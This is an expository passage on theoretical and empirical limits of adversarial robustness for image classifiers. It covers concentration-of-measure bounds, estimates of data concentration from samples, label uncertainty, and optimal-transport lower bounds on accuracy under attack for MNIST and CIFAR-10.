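A concentration bound can explain where a network's accuracy falls only if the data are concentrated enough to force the fall there. The best evidence that this can happen comes from an artificial task. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3 and points spread evenly over each.

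On the inner sphere, the isoperimetric inequality limits the average distance from a point to the nearest error to about Φ⁻¹(1 − err)/√500, where err is the clean error rate. The limit is 0.104 for an error rate of 1% and 0.213 for one in a million, so a classifier has to make ten thousand times fewer errors to double the limit on its robustness.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using four random starts for each combination of three designs and five training set sizes. The simplest design had one hidden layer, and the largest had eight layers and 29 million parameters. At various points in training, they estimated the clean error from a million random points and used PGD, restricted to the sphere, to find the nearest errors to 100 points. The average distance was close to the limit for all three designs, so the clean error is enough to predict where accuracy falls in this task.

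The agreement was shown only for networks that made enough errors to estimate an error rate. Another network, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 10 million random points from each sphere. Its clean error on the inner sphere is therefore probably below 3 in 10 million, which would allow an average distance to the nearest error of at least 0.22. PGD found errors at an average distance of 0.18. The simplest design, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned a perfect boundary when training data were unlimited, so an attacker had no errors to find on the spheres.

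The fall is gradual even in this task, as it was for the round cap in 784 dimensions. The limit is also easier to reach here, because a sphere looks the same in every direction. Every flat cut that removes 1% of the sphere expands at the same rate, which is the slowest possible, so a network can reach the limit with its errors in any direction. Images vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues found a half-space along MNIST's direction of greatest variation that contains 1% of the digits, and the average ℓ2 distance from a digit to this half-space is 6.59. Another half-space, along a direction with little variation, contains only 0.01% of the digits, but the average distance to it is 0.084. A network with very few errors on MNIST can therefore still be far less robust than the data allow.

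### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, looked for a similar link between errors and distances on photographs. They started from a correctly labelled image and added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each pixel. If the decision boundary near the image is flat, the share μ of noisy copies that the network misclassifies determines the ℓ2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error:

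distance = −sΦ⁻¹(μ).

For s = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the distance to the nearest error is 0.23. Noise with s = 0.1 has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, so a typical noisy copy is about 24 times as far from the image as the nearest error is.

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. The formula predicts that the nearest error is at a distance of 2.33 times this level. They compared this distance with that of the nearest error PGD could find. They tested three CIFAR-10 networks (one with standard training, one trained on noisy images and one adversarially trained) and two ImageNet networks. For most images, the two distances were close. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

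The formula can fail badly on a single image. With noise of s = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.25 from the photograph. PGD targeting a chosen wrong label found an error at 0.19, but an attack that allowed any wrong label found one at 0.024.

Ford and colleagues also tested a true concentration bound. The noisy copies of an image follow a Gaussian distribution, so by the isoperimetric inequality the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −sΦ⁻¹(μ), where s is the standard deviation of the noise and μ is the fraction of noisy copies that the network misclassifies. This holds whatever the shape of the decision boundary. They attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test image with 200 steps of PGD, and the median distances were close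 to this limit for all five networks. Concentration therefore explains why noisy images lie so close to errors.

However, the concentrated distribution in this experiment is the noise, which the researchers chose. For clean images, the inequality sets no limit, and the formula depends on the boundary being flat. The inequality also doesn't explain why accuracy would fall steeply across a whole test set. If the formula were exact, accuracy at ε would be the share of images for which noise of level ε/2.33 causes errors at most 1% of the time. The fall would be steep only if most images tolerated about the same amount of noise, and how much noise an image tolerates depends on the network.

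On MNIST, a network's accuracy under noise does not predict how well it resists attacks. With noise of s = 0.3, a standard network kept 96.9% accuracy, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept only 78.2%. Yet the adversarially trained network was harder to attack. Schott and colleagues measured an ℓ2 half-accuracy size of 1.4 for it and 1.1 for a standard network. Ford and colleagues point out that the adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round pixels to black or white, so its boundary is far from flat.

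Testing in noise can still detect gradient masking with little computation. Ford and colleagues tried it on several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none of the defences improved accuracy in noise.

### Estimating concentration from samples

A more direct test is to measure how concentrated the images are. This means finding the region with the smallest share of the data in its ε-expansion, among all regions of input space that contain at least a share α of the data. If α is the clean error, one minus the share in that expansion is the intrinsic robustness, the highest adversarial accuracy that any classifier with at least that clean error can reach.

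The distribution of the data is unknown, and there are too many regions to search them all. An unrestricted search would also overfit. For example, tiny balls around 1% of the training images form a region that contains 1% of the sample and hardly expands, but new images almost never fall inside it. Researchers therefore restrict the search to simple shapes and measure the chosen region on held-out images.

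Such a search can only prove that robustness is possible. If a region contains 1% of the data and its expansion contains 2%, then intrinsic robustness is at least 98%, apart from sampling error. If the search finds only regions that expand quickly, one that expands more slowly may still exist.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, used boxes for ℓ∞ perturbations. The idea is that the error region should stay away from dense groups of images, since it would otherwise swallow a whole group as it expands. The method has four steps:

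1. Rank the training images by their ℓ1 distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and keep the densest part of the data.
2. Sort these images into T clusters.
3. Put a box around each cluster, and treat everything outside the boxes as the error region.
4. Adjust how many images to keep until the error region contains the required share α and its expansion is as small as possible.

The best region of this shape approaches the true optimum as the number of boxes and the amount of data grow, but with a limited sample, adding boxes also increases overfitting. For CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, 40 boxes worked best, and the expanded region contained 13.69% of the training images but 18.13% of the test images.

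Prescott and colleagues used half-spaces instead. The distance from a half-space to each image has an exact formula, and a half-space has far fewer parameters to search over, though it cannot follow the shape of the data as closely as many boxes can. A half-space expands slowly in ℓ∞ if the data vary widely along its weight vector and the vector has a small ℓ1 norm. The principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation, meet the first condition, and single-pixel directions meet the second. To find a compromise, the algorithm raises the weights of each principal component to increasing powers, which shifts the weight onto fewer pixels. For each candidate, it places the boundary so that the half-space contains a share α of the training images, then counts the images within ε of the half-space.

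The table shows the share of test images in the expanded region. The required share before expansion was 1% for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10, roughly the clean error rates of the best classifiers at the time.

| Data set | ε in ℓ∞ | Boxes | Half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.64% | 1.35% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 5.89% | 1.52% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 9.92% | 1.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.28% |
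| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 13.66% | 5.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% |

Expanding the half-spaces hardly increases the share of the data they contain. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the chosen half-space contains 1.25% of the test digits before expansion and 1.75% after it, so concentration limits robustness only weakly.

Tests on data with a known minimum expansion show that boxes can overestimate it. For a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, with α = 5% and ε = 1, the theoretical minimum is about 26%. Prescott and colleagues' half-spaces came close to this, but the best region made from boxes gave 89.75%. With α = 50%, the expansion of every region the boxes produced contained the whole sample.

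Repeating the half-space search on a single class would test the case that Dohmatob's theorem covers. The best half-space for all ten digits might contain mostly images of one digit, so the pooled result may not hold for each class. The main difficulty is the smaller sample. With 3,000 test images of one digit and α = 1%, only about 30 images fall inside the region, and the standard error of the region's share of the images is about 0.2 percentage points.

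### Comparing the estimates with real networks

Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their regions with the robust networks of Mądry and colleagues. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, they searched for a region containing about 1.2% of the digits, to match the network's clean error. Its expansion contained 8.28% of the digits, and the best published attack fooled the network on 10.70%. They concluded that the network's robustness was close to the intrinsic limit. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 29.21% and 52.96%, a large gap that concentration could not explain.

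The half-space results overturned the conclusion about MNIST. A half-space with nearly the same clean error expands to cover only 1.75% of the images, so the 8.28% found for a region made from boxes reflected the limits of the search rather than of the data. Gowal and colleagues' certified network had already provided evidence for this in 2018. It misclassifies 1.66% of clean digits and provably at most 8.05% at ε = 0.3, so its error set expands less than the region made from boxes.

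On CIFAR-10, networks have improved but remain far from the limit. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) reports 66% adversarial accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 for the best network at that time, which had a clean error of about 8%.

| Classifier or region | Clean error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| **MNIST, ε = 0.3** | | |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 1.2% | at least 10.70% |
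| Region made from boxes | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| Gowal and colleagues' certified network | 1.66% | at most 8.05% |
| Half-space | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| **CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255** | | |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 12.70% | at least 52.96% |
| Best network in 2021 | about 8% | at least 34% |
| Region made from boxes | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| Half-space | 5.22% | 6.28% |

The difference between the concentration limit and measured accuracy is largest for standard networks, which Dohmatob's experiment used. The standard MNIST network that Johnson and Rim attacked in 2026 fell from 99.48% accuracy to zero by ε = 0.15, while expansion of the half-spaces lowers the best possible accuracy by less than one percentage point even at ε = 0.4.

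The gap is also wide in ℓ2, where Mahloujifar and colleagues built regions from balls. One of their MNIST regions contained 1.02% of the digits, and expanding it by an ℓ2 distance of 3.16 raised its share to 4.15%. That distance is nearly three times the half-accuracy size of standard networks. Expanding a similar region by 1.5 raised its share to 2.12%, while attacks of that size fooled Schott and colleagues' generative classifier on 20% of the digits.

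These estimates assume that a perturbation does not change what the image shows, so they do not include the grey-image limit at an ℓ∞ size of 0.5. The MNIST figures are therefore most useful well below that size, including in the range where standard networks fail.

### The variance check

Another check needs no search and applies directly to Dohmatob's theorem. If a class satisfies T2 with noise level σ, then σ is at least the class's standard deviation in every direction. Suppose the class has variance V along some direction, and its density is multiplied by 1 + tx, where x is the signed distance from the mean along that direction and t is small. This shifts the mean by tV, so every transport plan moves points by at least tV on average. The relative entropy of the new distribution is approximately t²V/2, so T2 requires tV ≤ σt√V, or √V ≤ σ.

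The argument uses only the average distance moved, so it also holds for T1, the weaker inequality that is enough for the blow-up lemma. This matters because, as Xiong and colleagues point out, MNIST might not satisfy T2, and strictly speaking it does not, since stored pixels take only 256 separate values. But any collection of 784-pixel images with values from 0 to 1 satisfies T1 with σ = 14, half the largest possible ℓ2 distance. The lemma therefore applies to MNIST, and the strength of its bound depends on how small σ can be.

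Gilmer and colleagues' half-space gives a lower bound on σ for all ten digits together. The half-space contains 1% of the data, so restricting the data to it gives a relative entropy of log 100 ≈ 4.61. Moving the restricted data back to the full distribution requires an average distance of at least 6.59. Hence 6.59 ≤ σ√(2 × 4.61), so σ is at least 2.17. For a clean error of 0.9%, as in Schott and colleagues' standard network, the bound threshold is at least 6.7. The network's measured half-accuracy size is 1.1, about a sixth of this lower bound.

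The pooled digits vary more than a single class does because they include the differences between digits, so 2.17 may be too high for one class. But if a pixel at the edge of a stroke is white in a third of the sevens and black in the rest, its standard deviation is 0.47. That pixel alone puts the threshold at 1.45 or higher for the same clean error, which is still above the half-accuracy size of 1.1. Every class of handwritten digits is likely to have such pixels.

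The variation of a single pixel is not enough to rule out a sharper bound. If the class were Gaussian with σ = 0.47, the exact Gaussian bound would limit the half-accuracy size to 1.1, the size at which the network fails. But neighbouring pixels vary together as writers slant or thicken a stroke. If nine neighbouring pixels always changed together, the standard deviation in their shared direction would be 1.41, and the limit would be 3.3.

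The smallest σ a class can have is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of its images, which takes seconds to compute on MNIST. With this value of σ, if σ√(2 log(1/err)) exceeds the measured ℓ2 half-accuracy size, the transport theorem does not explain the fall. If it is smaller, the result is inconclusive, because the true σ may be much larger than the standard deviation in any direction.

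Gilmer and colleagues had already found that MNIST networks were less robust than the data seemed to allow. Their standard network had a clean error of 0.7% and an average ℓ2 distance of 1.3 to the nearest error, compared with 6.59 for their half-space. They estimated an average distance of 5.0 for Mądry and colleagues' network but warned that the true distance was probably smaller. Schott and colleagues later confirmed this with stronger attacks.

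### Could a network learn these regions?

The half-space results show that robust error regions exist, but not that training can produce a classifier with such errors. To err exactly on the chosen half-space, a classifier would have to compute the correct label everywhere and then output a wrong one inside the half-space. Prescott and colleagues leave open whether any learning method could find such a classifier.

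Zhang and Evans extend this objection by pointing out that the search for a region ignores the labels, so randomly reassigning them would not change the result. Their example has two Gaussian classes on either side of a boundary. The half-space that expands most slowly lies on the far side of one class, away from the other, where the images are so easy to classify that any reasonable method would get them right. Real errors occur mostly near the boundary, where an error region can expand into many more images.

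To make the search more realistic, they required the error region to contain ambiguous images. CIFAR-10H, a data set of human judgements, records how groups of people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. From these records, Zhang and Evans define the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share choosing the official label) + (largest share choosing any other label).

If 60% of people choose the official label "cat" and 30% choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.7. It is 0 if everyone chooses the official label and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1. The images that the leading robust networks misclassified had average uncertainties between 0.17 and 0.23, so these networks' errors fall disproportionately on ambiguous images.

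Zhang and Evans then searched for slowly expanding regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. At an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 and a clean error of 8%, the estimated limit on adversarial accuracy fell from about 90% to about 82%. The best network reached 66%, so it failed on 34% of the images. Of these 34 percentage points, 8 are clean errors, about 2 come from concentration alone and about 8 come from the uncertainty requirement. The remaining 16 are unexplained.

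Zhang and Evans found the 82% figure with a greedy search over unions of boxes, so we know only that at least 82% is possible under their constraint. They overstate this result when they describe 82% as the most that one can hope for, because a better search might raise it, as half-spaces did for MNIST. The constraint also comes from the errors of current networks, and future networks might make different ones.

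A smaller experiment let a classifier decline to answer on ambiguous images. Leaving out the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty raised one network's adversarial accuracy at 8/255 from 59.5% to 60.4%. If the network had failed on all of them, the figure would have risen to 60.7%. The network was therefore failing on nearly all of the most ambiguous images, but there are too few of them to account for much of its vulnerability.

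Bastounis and colleagues give an example where labels matter even when a classifier makes no clean errors. The data are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and each point is labelled by its hemisphere. Nearly all points lie close to the equator, which is the true boundary between the classes, so small changes can move them across it. Dohmatob's theorem gives no limit for a perfect classifier on these data, because the classifier's clean error is zero. The vulnerability arises because the two classes touch, and a search that ignores labels cannot detect it.

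For MNIST, the certified network largely resolves the objection about learning. Gowal and colleagues trained it with ordinary gradient methods and a modified loss, and it stays accurate far beyond the perturbation sizes at which standard networks fail. These studies include no comparable network for CIFAR-10, so the distance between the learnable limit and the half-space estimate for that dataset remains unknown.

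### Data confined to small regions

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) take the opposite approach in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* and ask what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They call a class concentrated if nearly all of it lies in a region of very small volume, and Shafahi and colleagues use the word in a similar sense. This is different from concentration of measure. A uniform distribution over a high-dimensional sphere, for example, has strong concentration of measure but covers the whole sphere. "Localised" is a clearer word for the property Pal and colleagues describe.

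Robustness provably requires localised data. Suppose a classifier of d-dimensional inputs inside a ball of radius 1 has adversarial error of at most δ under ℓ2 perturbations of size ε. Then, for at least one class, a share of at least 1 − δ of the data lies in a region whose volume is at most exp(−dε) times the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. This is because a robustly classified point must lie at least ε inside the region assigned to its class, and removing a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional body removes almost all its volume. For example, shrinking the radius of a 784-dimensional ball from 1 to 0.9 leaves only about 10⁻³⁶ of its volume.

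If people or certified networks can classify images robustly, natural images must be localised in this sense. Pal and colleagues suggest that this explains how robust classifiers can exist despite the impossibility theorems. Localisation alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because all the classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues show that a robust classifier does exist if each class mostly avoids the other classes' regions, even after those regions expand by 2ε.

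One of their examples shows that Shafahi and colleagues' bound for the sphere can be uninformative even when a simple classifier is very robust. The first class lies within 0.1 of a pole, and the second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class's density grows without limit near the pole, so the bound gives no information. But in 784 dimensions nearly all of the second class lies near the equator, about 1.57 from the pole. A classifier with its boundary 0.8 from the pole therefore withstands every perturbation of size 0.6 on the first class and on all but about one in a million points of the second.

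The second class in this example is almost the uniform sphere, the standard case of concentration of measure. Adversarial accuracy on this class does not fall early, because the classifier misclassifies less than one part in 10¹¹⁰ of it. Concentration of measure harms a classifier only if its errors have non-negligible probability before any perturbation.

For the same reason, some impossibility theorems still apply to localised data. Consider an extremely localised Gaussian class, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each of 784 directions. Any classifier that gets 2% of this class wrong loses half its accuracy on it by an ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.002. Localisation makes bounds based on peak density, such as Shafahi and colleagues', ineffective because the density becomes very large. Bounds based on clean error, such as Dohmatob's, still apply, and they become stricter as the class's noise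 level falls. Such a class is safe only if the classifier makes almost no errors on it, which is easy if the other classes are far away.

Pal and colleagues also built a classifier for data that lie near several low-dimensional flat subspaces, one for each class. It approximates an image by a combination of a few training images and predicts from their labels. The prediction provably stays the same as long as the combination uses the same training images, which is true throughout a polyhedron that can extend far from the image in some directions. On MNIST, with each image scaled to length 1, they found perturbations inside these polyhedra that their classifier handled correctly but that fooled a network protected by randomised smoothing, a standard method that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. This shows that a classifier can use the structure of the data to gain robustness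 in particular directions. The result does not by itself raise the certified ℓ2 curve, because the polyhedra do not contain every ℓ2 perturbation of the same length.

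## Computing the limit set by overlap between classes

Concentration bounds assume some clean error, but overlap between classes can lower adversarial accuracy even for a classifier with no clean errors. If an attacker can turn a seven and a three into the same image, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong, since it gives that image only one label. Two images from different classes conflict in this way when they are at most 2ε apart, because their midpoint is then within ε of both.

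*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives an exact limit from such conflicts for two equally common classes. Given k sevens and k threes, let m be the largest number of pairs that can be formed from a seven and a conflicting three, using each image at most once. Every classifier makes at least one error per pair under attack, so its error rate on the 2k images is at least m/(2k).

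Some classifier reaches this limit. By König's theorem, the smallest set of images that includes at least one member of every conflicting pair has exactly m members. Without those m images, no seven conflicts with a three. A classifier that labels everything within ε of a remaining seven as 7 and everything else as 3 is therefore correct everywhere within ε of each remaining image.

The matching is also an optimal transport problem. Moving a seven onto a three costs 0 if they conflict and 1 if they do not. If C is the average cost of the cheapest plan, then

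best adversarial accuracy at ε = (1 + C)/2.

This formula also holds for continuous distributions, and *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a shorter proof. Unlike Dohmatob's bound, the formula applies at every ε. For a sample of images, one computes the distance between every pair of images from different classes, marks the pairs at most 2ε apart, and runs a standard matching routine on them.

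### An example with eight images

Suppose the ℓ2 distances between four sevens and four threes are as follows.

| | Three A | Three B | Three C | Three D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Seven B | 7 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Seven C | 9 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Seven D | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Below ε = 2 there are no conflicts, and the best accuracy is 100%.

| ε | Most pairs that can be matched | Best accuracy | Images to give up |
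|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 87.5% | Seven A |
| 3 | 1 | 87.5% | Seven A |
| 3.5 | 2 | 75% | Seven A, Three A |
| 4 | 3 | 62.5% | Seven A, Threes A and B |
| 4.5 | 3 | 62.5% | Threes A, B and C |
| 5 | 4 | 50% | all four threes |

At ε = 3, Seven A conflicts with three threes, but the classifier can resolve all three conflicts by misclassifying only Seven A. Counting the images that have a conflict would therefore overstate the forced error. At ε = 4.5, seven of the eight images have a conflict, yet the best classifier still gets five right.

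The best classifier can change abruptly while the best accuracy stays the same. Between ε = 4 and ε = 4.5, the best classifier switches from failing on Seven A to failing on Three C. From ε = 5 onwards, no classifier beats one that labels every image a seven, so the limit stays at 50%.

### Two Gaussian classes

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal prove that a linear classifier is optimal for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. If the standard deviation is the same in every direction, this classifier's accuracy under ℓ2 attack falls smoothly as ε grows and reaches 50% at ε = ‖μ‖₂. Beyond that point, a fixed linear classifier's accuracy would keep falling towards zero, so the best classifier instead gives the same answer for every input.

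Under ℓ∞ attack, the adversary can shift every feature by up to ε. This makes any feature whose mean is at most ε useless, so the best classifier ignores it. Suppose one feature has mean 2, the other 783 have mean 0.06, and all have standard deviation 1. At ε = 0.06, the adversary has made 783 of the 784 features useless, but the best possible accuracy has fallen only from 99.5% to 97.4%.

### Curves for digits, clothes and photographs

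Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, computed limits for pairs of classes, using 5,000 training images per class. The limit falls below 100% at an ℓ2 size of about 3.0 for threes and sevens in MNIST, and about 4.0 for cats and horses in CIFAR-10. In the 2019 paper, which used 2,000 images per class, the CIFAR-10 limit also reached chance at a much larger ε than the limits for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

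Trained networks fail on the datasets in a different order. In the 2019 experiments, adversarial training stopped converging beyond ε = 1.5 on CIFAR-10, 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal suspect that this happens because too many attacked images lie near the boundary. On CIFAR-10, however, the accuracy limit is still 100% at ε = 1.5, so conflicts between the training images cannot be what prevents convergence there.

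The gap is smaller for the easier pairs. The 2021 paper measures it by cross-entropy, which is log 2 (about 0.693) for a classifier that guesses between two classes. At ε = 3.0 on MNIST, an adversarially trained network had a loss under attack of 0.106 on training images and 0.236 on test images. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least log 2, so the network's measured accuracy was at least 85% on training images and 66% on test images.

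For dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, the least possible loss was 0.305 at ε = 4.6 and 0.401 at ε = 5.0. If the least possible loss is H, the least possible error is between L and H/(2 log 2), where L ≤ ½ solves −L log L − (1 − L) log(1 − L) = H. The best possible accuracy is therefore between 78% and 91% at ε = 4.6, and between 71% and 86% at ε = 5.0. An adversarially trained network came fairly close to the least possible loss, with losses of 0.349 and 0.451.

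A larger network had a measured training loss of 0.387 at ε = 5.0, below the minimum possible value of 0.401. If both figures refer to the same images, AutoAttack must have missed some of the damage an attacker could do. The limit can therefore also be used to check attacks, since the true accuracy under attack cannot exceed it.

### More than two classes

With ten classes, an attacker may be able to turn images of several digits into the same image. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, therefore replace conflicting pairs with conflicting groups, which are sets of images from different classes that all lie within ε of some common image. Let q be the probability that a classifier, which may choose labels at random, gets a given image right under the worst attack. The best accuracy is the solution to a linear program that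 maximizes the average of q, subject to the values in every group adding up to at most 1.

The best possible accuracy can depend on overlaps among three classes as well as between pairs. Suppose three images come from three equally common classes, and each is at an ℓ2 distance of 6 from the other two. At ε = 3, the attacker can turn both images in any pair into their midpoint, but no image lies within 3 of all three. A classifier that chooses at random between the two candidates at each midpoint gets every image right half of the time. A classifier with fixed labels can protect only one of the three images, so its accuracy is one third. At ε = 3.46, the attacker can turn all three into the same image, and the best accuracy with random choice also falls to one third. Random choice gives no such advantage when there are only two classes.

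The full calculation is slow because there are so many groups. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, Dai and colleagues needed about three minutes with pairs alone and almost three hours with groups of up to three, and the calculation with groups of four did not finish within a day. Leaving out larger groups still gives a valid upper limit on accuracy, and at small ε it makes almost no difference. At ε = 3, CIFAR-10 had 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, none of which changed the result. *Genetic column generation for computing lower bounds for adversarial classification* (2025) proposes another method for this kind of calculation, and *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the theory from counting errors to other loss functions.

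For three MNIST classes (1, 4 and 7), Dai and colleagues solved the problem exactly. Their results give the following limits on accuracy.

| ε in ℓ2 | Full training set | 1,000 training images per class | Test set, 1,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 2.5 | 97.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 91.2% | 92.3% |
| 3.5 | 74.1% | 77.2% | 78.2% |
| 4 | not computed | 59.2% | 60.1% |

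Chance accuracy is 33.3% here, so accuracy can fall by at most 66.7 percentage points. By interpolation in the third column, the limit has completed a tenth of this fall at ε = 2.85 and half of it at ε = 3.79. The gap between these two sizes is about a quarter of the larger one. For a linear classifier on Gaussian data with 2% clean error, the gap between the sizes that give 90% and 50% accuracy is about 0.6 of the larger one. The limit therefore falls fairly steeply, but not suddenly.

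The limit also falls at much larger perturbations than the accuracy of real networks does. The ten-class MNIST networks that Schott and colleagues tested had ℓ2 half-accuracy sizes between 0.9 and 2.3, where conflicts are still rare. Dai and colleagues cite certified networks with errors of 27% at ε = 1.52 and 44% at ε = 2.0 on MNIST, and of 60% at ε = 1.0 and 80% at ε = 2.0 on CIFAR-10. They put the forced error at zero in all four cases, though their three-class results imply about 0.1% for MNIST at ε = 2.0. Part of the gap may arise because loose proofs overstate the networks' error. But when Dai and colleagues used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, to train a network on CIFAR-10 planes, birds and ships, its error was about 60%, compared with 67% for guessing, at a size where the forced error was near zero.

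Most of the forced error comes from a few similar classes. On MNIST at ε = 3, the pairs 4–9 and 7–9 have far higher forced errors than any other pair. The average ℓ2 distance from an image to the nearest image of another class ranges from 4.33 for ones to 7.07 for zeros. On CIFAR-10 it ranges from 8.22 for deer to 10.91 for trucks. Half of this distance is a quick estimate of the ε at which conflicts become common, though it ignores the possibility that many images conflict with the same few.

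### Why the limit says little in ℓ∞

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in datasets including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from some of the ImageNet classes). Half of this distance is the smallest perturbation size at which two images of different classes can be turned into the same image.

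| Data set | Usual ε | Smallest distance, training images | First conflict | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

For the last two data sets, Yang and colleagues first removed a few duplicate images with different labels and some very noisy images. A single bad pair can reduce the smallest distance to zero but adds only one error to the matching limit.

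Below the size of the first conflict, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class gets every training image right under attack, because an altered image is still less than half the separation from its own class and so more than half the separation from every other class. For MNIST training images, the limit is therefore 100% up to an ℓ∞ size of 0.369. It is down to chance at 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same grey image. The whole fall happens between these two sizes, above the usual test sizes of 0.1 and 0.3. On CIFAR-10, according to Pydi and Jog, the limit for cats and dogs is still 100% at 40/255. Researchers rarely test beyond 8/255.

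Class separation is also a poor guide to the perturbation size to use in training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from training with perturbations less than a fifth of the size that class separation suggests.

### From a sample to the full distribution

On average, the accuracy limit computed from a sample overestimates the limit for the full distribution. The best classifier for the distribution has the same expected accuracy on a random sample as on the distribution, and the best classifier for that sample does at least as well. Adding images therefore tends to lower the limit. In the three-class MNIST problem at ε = 3, it drops from 91.2% with 1,000 images per class to 89.0% with the full training set.

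In high dimensions, the sample limit can be far above the true limit. Suppose two classes have the same standard Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions. No classifier can tell them apart, so the best accuracy is 50% even at ε = 0. But two random points are typically about 39.6 apart, and with 5,000 points per class, there will almost certainly be no pair within 30 of each other. The sample limit is therefore still 100% at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 15. Bhagoji and colleagues' simulations in the 2021 paper show the same effect for Gaussian classes with different means. The gap between the sample limit and the true limit was small in 2 dimensions and larger in 100.

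Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their distances describe samples, not whole distributions. They argue that close images of different classes must be rare, since they found none between the test and training sets. The Gaussian example weakens this argument, because new points would lie far from all earlier ones even if both classes had the same distribution. The relevant comparison is between an image's distance to its own class and its distance to other classes. In ℓ∞, MNIST digits are often no closer to their own class than to others. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports a test accuracy of 21% for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training digit.

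A network can reach the sample limit and still do poorly on new images under attack. In the 2021 paper, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 size of 1.0 reduced the training loss to zero, the lowest possible value, but accuracy on attacked test images was just above the 50% expected by chance with two classes.

One way to correct for gaps between samples is to replace each image with a distribution of similar images. Pydi and Jog used a Gaussian centred on each image, which raised the forced error for CIFAR-10 cats and dogs at ε = 3 from zero to 25%. Their noise level is half the mean distance between images of the two classes. If that is the standard deviation in each pixel, as their covariance implies, the noise is several times the brightness range, and the 25% applies to images that are mostly noise. A narrower Gaussian would give a lower forced error, and the images alone do not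 determine the right width. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) addresses the sampling problem with central limit theorems, which describe how estimates from a sample vary around their true values.
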